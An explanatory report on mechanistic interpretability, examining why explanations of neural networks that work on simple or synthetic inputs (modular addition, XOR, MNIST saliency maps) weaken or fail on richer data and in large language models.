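# Why interpretability methods that work on simple inputs fail on richer ones

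## Explanations of neural networks and the inputs they are tested on

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, and researchers must work out what those numbers compute. Many of the clearest explanations so far came from simple inputs, such as small images, artificial puzzles and sentences filled in from a template. On more varied inputs, similar explanations have often turned out weaker, and some were wrong.

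Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and is asked "Who loves pie?" The usual explanation was that the model registers that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the name from that clause. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found strong support for a similar account in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used stories in which two characters each filled one container with one drink. The researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one story into its processing of another, choosing the pair so that a model relying on order of mention would name a drink that was the right answer to neither story. The model consistently named that drink across 80 cases. When they copied from later layers, where the model had already retrieved its answer, it gave the first story's answer in all 80.

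*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) then extended the list to 20 clauses. Position still governed the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Two other mechanisms accounted for the rest. One looks up the clause by the word in the question, and the other follows a direct pointer to the answer word. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the model's, with 1 for a perfect match. The position-only explanation averaged 0.44, lower than the 0.50 that would result from spreading the probability evenly over all 20 answers. An explanation that combined the three mechanisms scored 0.95.

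These scores come from a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, but model size does not explain the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the number of clauses from 3 to 20 within the same model and found that the middle positions weakened. They found the same pattern in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional explanation worked for lists of two or three, but earlier studies with seven clauses had already found that it fit only loosely.

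### What there is to explain

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A neuron is a single hidden unit, and its activation is high for some inputs and low for others.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, work on one token at a time and usually contain the transformer's neurons. After the final layer, the model computes the next token from the residual stream at the last token.

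A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis proposes that this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons, using overlapping directions, which works because few features are active at once.

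### The main kinds of method

In this report, an explanation is a simpler account of what a network or one of its parts computes that can be tested against the network. Five kinds of method produce most explanations.

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of one input that mattered most to the output. In an example from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the map for a photograph that a network labels "cat" might highlight the ears. Most methods for making these maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

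Researchers use top-activating examples to describe a single neuron or direction. They run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common. The resulting description depends on which inputs they ran, and it explains little about the neuron's weaker responses, which may be far more numerous.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every language model tested, but several models that had not yet had assistant training did not use that information in their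 answers.

Circuits get closer to cause and effect. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, then repeats one of the runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. If the output changes, that component matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Patching between these prompts can reveal which components make the difference between Paris and Rome, but not how the model comes to name a city at all, because both prompts require one.

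The same limit applies to ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with its average deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Information that stays constant is kept, so the ablation doesn't reveal the components that produce it. The choice of inputs therefore partly determines which behavior the circuit explains.

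The last method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They hope each latent matches one feature, even where superposition has spread that feature over many neurons. The results depend on the data used to train the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. They also cite a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which researchers replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. Performance fell by 10% when the SAE had trained on data from the task, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text.

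### Faithfulness is an average

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most of the literature either defines the word informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or ties it to a particular test. A definition that covers most of the tests is how closely the explanation's predictions match what the network does on a stated set of inputs. That set, together with how often each input occurs in it, is the input distribution. If $p(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ and $s(x)$ measures how well the explanation matches the network on it, then faithfulness on the distribution $D$ is

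$$F(D) = \sum_x p(x)\, s(x).$$

When the inputs fall into groups, an explanation's overall faithfulness is the average of its faithfulness on each group, weighted by the group's share of the data. An explanation can therefore be badly wrong about a small group with little effect on the overall score.

Suppose a network sorts a shop's mail into complaints and everything else, and someone proposes that it does so by counting negative words. Of 1,000 test messages, 950 are plainly worded, and the word-counting explanation predicts the network's verdict on 931 of them. The other 50 are sarcastic complaints ("Lovely, my third kettle this month"). The network has learned to recognise these as complaints, but the explanation predicts its verdict on only 5. The explanation's faithfulness, meaning the share of all messages on which it matches the network, is 936 out of 1,000, or about 94%. At a shop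 where 400 of every 1,000 messages are sarcastic, the same hit rates would give a faithfulness of about 63%. A separate score for sarcastic messages would have revealed the explanation's weakness in the first test, but someone would have had to suspect that sarcasm mattered in order to measure it.

Real circuits show gaps of this size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested circuits on prompts that list which object is in which box, a task closely related to the jam-and-pie task. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

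Scores can also vary widely between individual prompts. For the best-studied circuit in GPT-2, which completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that when scores vary this much between inputs, a circuit built from their average is an unreliable estimate and can change with the sample.

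A low score on one prompt does not always mean, though, that the model did something different on that prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that the score on a single prompt can rise and fall as connections are added to the circuit, even though each addition should bring the circuit closer to the full model. Scores are probably reliable only when averaged over groups of similar inputs.

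Even when a circuit scores well on every group of inputs, researchers can be wrong about what it is. Rai and colleagues pooled addition problems with the object-and-box prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The pooled circuit was mostly two mechanisms combined. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both.

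### What makes inputs rich

"Richer" and "more realistic" are vague words, and they cover several properties that can vary independently. A rich distribution has many or all of these:

- Separate groups. Statisticians call a group of this kind a mode. A collection of text might contain recipes, legal contracts and computer code, and a network may process each in its own way.
- Composition. Some inputs consist of reusable parts that combine by rules. Ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects make 1,000 sentences out of 30 words, so a test set of a few dozen sentences leaves most combinations untried.
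- Correlated features. Skis tend to appear with snow. If they always do, no amount of looking at activations will settle which of the two a neuron responds to.
- Rare cases. Natural data have a long tail of inputs that seldom occur, and a random sample will mostly miss them.
- Irrelevant detail, such as a change of wording, filler sentences or a cluttered background.
- Length, which gives the network more material to keep apart and more places to find it.

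An explanation may hold under one kind of change to the input and fail under another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested their three-mechanism account with several such changes. Phrasing each clause in twelve different ways made no difference. Adding filler sentences had little effect at first, even when they made the text ten times as long. But at 10,000 tokens of filler, the balance between the mechanisms had shifted, and positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except in the first clause. The position-only account had failed under a different change, an increase in the number of clauses.

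A circuit search can return different circuits for different inputs even when the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a copying task with tokens that were rare or common in the models' training data, and changed nothing else. The search returned visibly different circuits for the two kinds of token. But the circuits worked on each other's inputs, and a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest of the five models. In a control task where small models used two different mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference. A different circuit is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism until someone tests it on the other inputs.

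The word "multimodal" has two unrelated meanings here. In statistics, a distribution is multimodal if it has several modes, so a text-only collection of recipes and contracts can count as multimodal. In everyday talk about AI, a model is multimodal if it accepts several sensory modalities, such as text and images, even if every image it receives is the same kind of chest X-ray.

### Two experiments that sound alike

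"We tried richer data" can describe two quite different experiments.

One kind of experiment keeps the network fixed and shows it more varied inputs. If an explanation then fails, it was too narrow, since the network has not changed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with long lists. Rai and colleagues did it more broadly, building 32 variants of four standard tasks. They changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself, and checked whether a circuit from one variant still worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

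The other experiment is to train a new network on more varied data. This network may learn a different rule from the old one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which the make-up of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. A network trained on varied data might be harder or easier to explain than the old one, and testing the old network on new inputs cannot show which. Explanations of the old network could fail on more varied inputs even if networks trained on such inputs are easier to explain.

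Good performance on the training distribution also does not show which rule a model has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. The models followed different rules on new kinds of input. The researchers could predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on the old inputs alone. But ablating those patterns showed that some suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern could predict a rule without helping to produce it.

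SAEs add a further complication because they have training data of their own. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that when the inputs change, say from one language to another, the model starts using directions that the old dictionary does not cover. Adjusting the dictionary to the new inputs restored faithfulness at least as well as retraining it from scratch did, so in that case the model was still readable with an updated dictionary.

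Most comparisons between simple and rich settings change more than the inputs. A small transformer on a synthetic puzzle and a commercial language model on real documents also differ in size, architecture and the tools that researchers can practically run on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits in two ways, once keeping only the connections that the search had selected and once keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. This change in method alone raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Sharkey and colleagues also note that researchers picked the early circuit tasks because they were easy to define and study, which would make simple settings look good even if richness did not make interpretation harder.

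### Four ways to break

When people say that an explanation "failed on richer data", they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The explanation may stop predicting the network's behaviour. The position-only account failed this way in the middle of long lists, and truth probes may fail on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that they do, but researchers disagree about whether the probes themselves are the cause. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that adding negated statements to a probe's training data improved its performance on other negated statements, which suggests that the cause is narrow training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. In that case, some models would have no single direction representing truth for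 a probe to find.

Alternatively, a component's meaning may change with the dataset. For example, people who looked at different text collections gave the same neuron in the language model BERT unrelated meanings. Each description fits the examples it came from, so only a comparison between collections reveals the conflict.

An explanation can also stay true but become too long to use. The position-only account, in which the model finds the clause and reads off the name, needs no fitted numbers. For a list of 20, the three-mechanism account that replaced it needs 44, with a separate weight for each position in two of its mechanisms and four more numbers for the third, which is still manageable. SAEs are a more extreme case. A larger dictionary reconstructs the activations better, but in the limit, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, it assigns one latent to every data point, so it explains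 nothing even though it is accurate.

Finally, the method may produce a plausible explanation whatever the network does. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of an image network's parameters with random ones. Many attribution methods produced nearly the same maps as before, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and Biderman and colleagues point out that SAEs can also yield plausible interpretations of an untrained network. A natural photograph is full of edges that people find meaningful, so a map that only traces them seems to explain the network. This failure would have been easier to notice on a synthetic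 puzzle with a known answer.

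## Small transformers on synthetic tasks, compared with language models

The best-known success in explaining a whole trained transformer comes from a synthetic task of this kind, addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Nine hours after 7 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because 7 + 9 = 16 and the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 9 = 4 (mod 12).

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The input was two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an equals sign, and the correct output was $c = a + b \bmod 113$. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about their order. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon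 memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### How the network adds

The trained network maps each number to a point on each of several circles, one per frequency. For frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 112 takes the point $k$ times round the circle. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

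The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are their angles on one circle, the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum give

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest one. Each frequency contributes a multiple of

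$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin(w_k c).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If $c = a + b \bmod 113$, then $a + b - c$ is 0 or 113, and the angle is zero or $k$ turns. That holds for every $k$, so all the cosines peak at the right answer.

The 12-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand with a single frequency, $k = 1$, so each hour is 30°. The number 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The number 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The first identity gives (−0.87 × 0) − (−0.5 × −1) = −0.5, and the second gives (−0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, which is 4 o'clock. Candidate 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

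On a 113-hour clock, one frequency would not separate the candidates well. With $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could put a neighbour ahead. The higher frequencies move neighbours far apart. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

### Why this explanation could be checked

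Nanda and colleagues tested the account at each stage. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores for all 113 candidates on all possible inputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss (a measure of the network's error) by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the part of the output that the explanation omits was mostly noise.

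Few other networks allow tests this thorough. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all, and the test could not underweight a group of inputs the way the shop's first test underweighted sarcastic complaints. The network also had a single task, with a right answer known in advance. Training helped too, because it included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which removed the memorised answers in the last phase and left the general method. Without weight decay or something like it, the network never generalised. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about extending their approach to larger models. They pointed out that larger models use more circuits on harder tasks, and that their own analysis had taken a lot of manual work.

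The mathematical tool also has to suit the task. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks using all the frequencies instead of a handful, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to the analysis. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network again shows a few clean frequencies, and its neurons fall into groups by frequency. Number theory supplied the right ordering here, but nothing comparable exists for most of what a language model does.

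### Clocks and pizzas

Even on modular addition, the explanation does not cover every network that solves the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the algorithm described above the "clock". Its middle step multiplies values from one number by values from the other, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention in one version of the network so that it did not depend on the input, that network learned a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza".

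The pizza algorithm starts with the same circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 240°. Doubling that angle gives 480°, which is the same as 120°, or 4 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

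This goes wrong for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for each candidate shows the problem:

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite points on the circle, and the network loses its signal. It compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

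Both networks answered every sum correctly when intact, so a researcher could not tell the two algorithms apart from the answers alone. The scores behind the answers did distinguish them, but less sharply than one might expect. On single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could have applied it to this network and reported a fairly good fit.

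Many of the networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers on clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged them along lines or tangled curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later work. These percentages don't describe standard transformers, because the experiments deliberately included many networks with weakened attention. But the task was the same throughout, so richer data cannot be why one explanation failed to cover all the networks.

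The pizza explanation also left out how the MLP carries out the angle-doubling step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this step by listing the MLP's output for every possible input. That check is sound for a few thousand inputs but impossible for ordinary text.

Clock and pizza networks differ in their details, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In its exact form, the theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4, it must be 4. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave one. In one pizza network,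 a neuron that was strongly active for some number was also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. This explanation covers both kinds of network, but it doesn't predict which sums a damaged pizza network gets wrong, because that depends on how the two algorithms differ.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks, but even a single network can have many explanations that all pass the standard tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic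 gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with what the neurons did. In total, the network had about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. A match counted as perfect if changing the activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

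These totals should be discounted somewhat. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, which is reasonable for studying where the computation happens but less so for studying what it is. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so different explanations can easily agree on all of them. Still, the result limits how much of the success with modular addition can be attributed to the small input set, because testing every input rules out unexpected behaviour but doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit.

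The number of possible explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median went from 38 circuit explanations to 910,000. The number fell as the researchers trained a single network on more logic gates at once, up to four gates, but they found no clear trend beyond that. They had expected the fall because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for redundant routes. This is modest evidence that richer training leaves fewer possible explanations of a network.

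Someone who only wants predictions on inputs like the tested ones can reasonably accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour. But someone who wants to edit the network, or to know what it will do on new inputs, has to choose between explanations that may lead to different answers.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a higher standard for explanations. An explanation should let us calculate from the weights how often a network is right, at least as accurately as random tests would estimate it with the same amount of computing. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases.

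ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks read the list one number at a time and update a small internal state. The version for two numbers has 10 parameters. The researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from its weights, very close to the rate they measured. They more or less understand the version for three numbers, which has 32 parameters. They have not managed to fully explain the version for ten numbers, which has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time.

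The researchers learned a good deal about the largest of the three. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list missing one earlier entry, which helps find the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they could account for only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons in this way. Most of the other 11 had dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation added up. By the looser standards of most circuit research, this might already have counted as a success.

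The inputs are lists of real numbers, so nobody can test them all. For the smallest network, the researchers could instead divide the possible inputs into a few regions, each with one simple formula for what the network computes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of processing steps, and longer lists take more steps. Attempts at a full explanation can therefore fail even on a plain numerical task with none of the variety of natural text. *AlgZoo* doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the networks for longer lists also have more neurons.

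### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 – 68 =" in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Using activation patching, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last token and the later MLP layers produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to answer correctly.

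Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out 158, but many raise the scores of groups of answers that include it, so 158 gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. However, they wrote the list of rules themselves, and a match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and the prompts that fit the rule.

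Their ablations give better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and lowered it less on other prompts. The researchers also used the rules alone to choose which neurons to remove for a given prompt, and this lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. The account explained the model's mistakes less well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, and those neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less.

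Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied much the same models and found something closer to the clock. They described the models' representation of a number $a$ with nine values: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a kind of helix, a number line that also winds round several circles. The periods suit numbers written in base 10. For example, the values with period 10 depend only on the last digit.

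To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its internal state at the first number with a reconstruction from these nine values. At its most effective layer, the reconstruction had about 86% of the effect of the real state, more than a general-purpose compression to nine values achieved. But the general-purpose compression did better than the helix on three other tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. The model therefore probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

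Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the same identities as the clock, and they don't rule out that it also uses other methods.

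The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 100 can single out a broad range, so a neuron that reads from the helix may well look like a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features and regard them as part of a larger mix. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the model ever computes the sum as one quantity. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that it does, because at some layers a nine-value helix for $a + b$ describes the last token's state better than a general-purpose compression to 27 values. But they could not isolate the step that builds this helix, so a collection of heuristics could still be building it.

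In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit path performs addition modulo 10, but the model seems to look the answer up instead of using rotations. They also found that the model uses the same addition mechanism in very different contexts, so this part of the explanation held up on more varied inputs.

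Some of the small-network result clearly carried over to language models. They also represent numbers with a few periodic waves, and a small share of their neurons does most of the computation. The single exact algorithm and the near-complete account of each step did not carry over. In GPT-J, replacing the important neurons' values with formulas preserved about 75% of the performance that the real values gave, while similar substitutions in Nanda and colleagues' network did not reduce accuracy.

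The difference must lie in the networks and how they learned, not in a larger set of test inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark used every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, or 10,000 problems, fewer than the 12,769 in modular addition. GPT-J has billions of parameters, learned from general text, and gets only 80.5% of these sums right, so an exact algorithm would not describe it. Training also went differently. In the small network, a general method replaced the memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training and found heuristics from the earliest point at which it could do arithmetic reasonably well. More heuristics accumulated over time, with no sign of a different mechanism underneath. Varied training data may be responsible, but the models also differ in size, training objective and how they split numbers into tokens, and no experiment here separates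 the effects of these factors.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training, shows a similar contrast between small and large models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained a simple form of it. If "Mr" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Mr Okafor", a model can predict "Okafor" by copying what followed "Mr" last time. In small transformers, two attention heads do this together. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies it as the prediction.

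For small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning. For larger models with MLPs, their evidence was mainly correlational. The heads formed at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved. Later summaries sometimes drop this distinction. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, cite the work as showing that induction heads are the main driver of in-context learning in general.

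Many prompts can't be completed by copying alone. In "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", for example, the answer "dry" doesn't appear in the prompt. Other researchers had found heads that seem to handle such cases by carrying a compact representation of the task (here, "give the opposite"), called a function vector. Inserting the vector into a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task.

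Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in twelve language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and more so in larger models. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near its start, and copying helps a lot with that. Induction heads exist in large models too, and the account of how they copy still holds, but the claim that they contribute most when a model learns a task from examples did not carry over. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so a study of only an early checkpoint would have described those heads as copying.

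## Small images and photographs

Experiments with images can isolate the effect of richer data more cleanly than comparisons of small networks with language models, because an experimenter can add something irrelevant to a picture and leave the rest alone. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021. They concern attribution maps and an older idea, disentangled representations, both of which are most convincing when a picture shows one object on a plain background.

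### Why a map of a digit looks right

MNIST is a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, white on a black background. The simplest attribution map for a network that classifies these digits is computed from one image and the network's score $S$ for the predicted digit. It shows the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ for each of the 784 pixels $x_i$.

If the network were just a weighted sum of two pixels, say $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, the gradient would be (3, −2) for every image. Several popular methods modify this basic map:

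- Gradient × input multiplies each value by the brightness of its pixel, which gives $(3x_1, -2x_2)$.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from black, then multiplies by the input.
- Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, so it marks regions instead of single pixels.

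In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so gradient × input leaves them blank and traces the digit whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result.

Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding results were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. In an MNIST image, the only edges belong to the digit, which is also the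 part a person would expect the network to use.

### Scrambling the network

Some kinds of map changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. They tested a large network trained on photographs from ImageNet and smaller ones trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

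Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop, and from a hybrid of Guided Backprop and GradCAM, hardly changed on any dataset. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the positive and negative values were reshuffled, and their rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

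In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, so they had learned nothing general about digits. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer.

These failures also occurred on MNIST, so photographs can't be their cause. For the methods that multiply by the input, MNIST was if anything more misleading than the photographs, because its empty background makes the digit stand out in any map.

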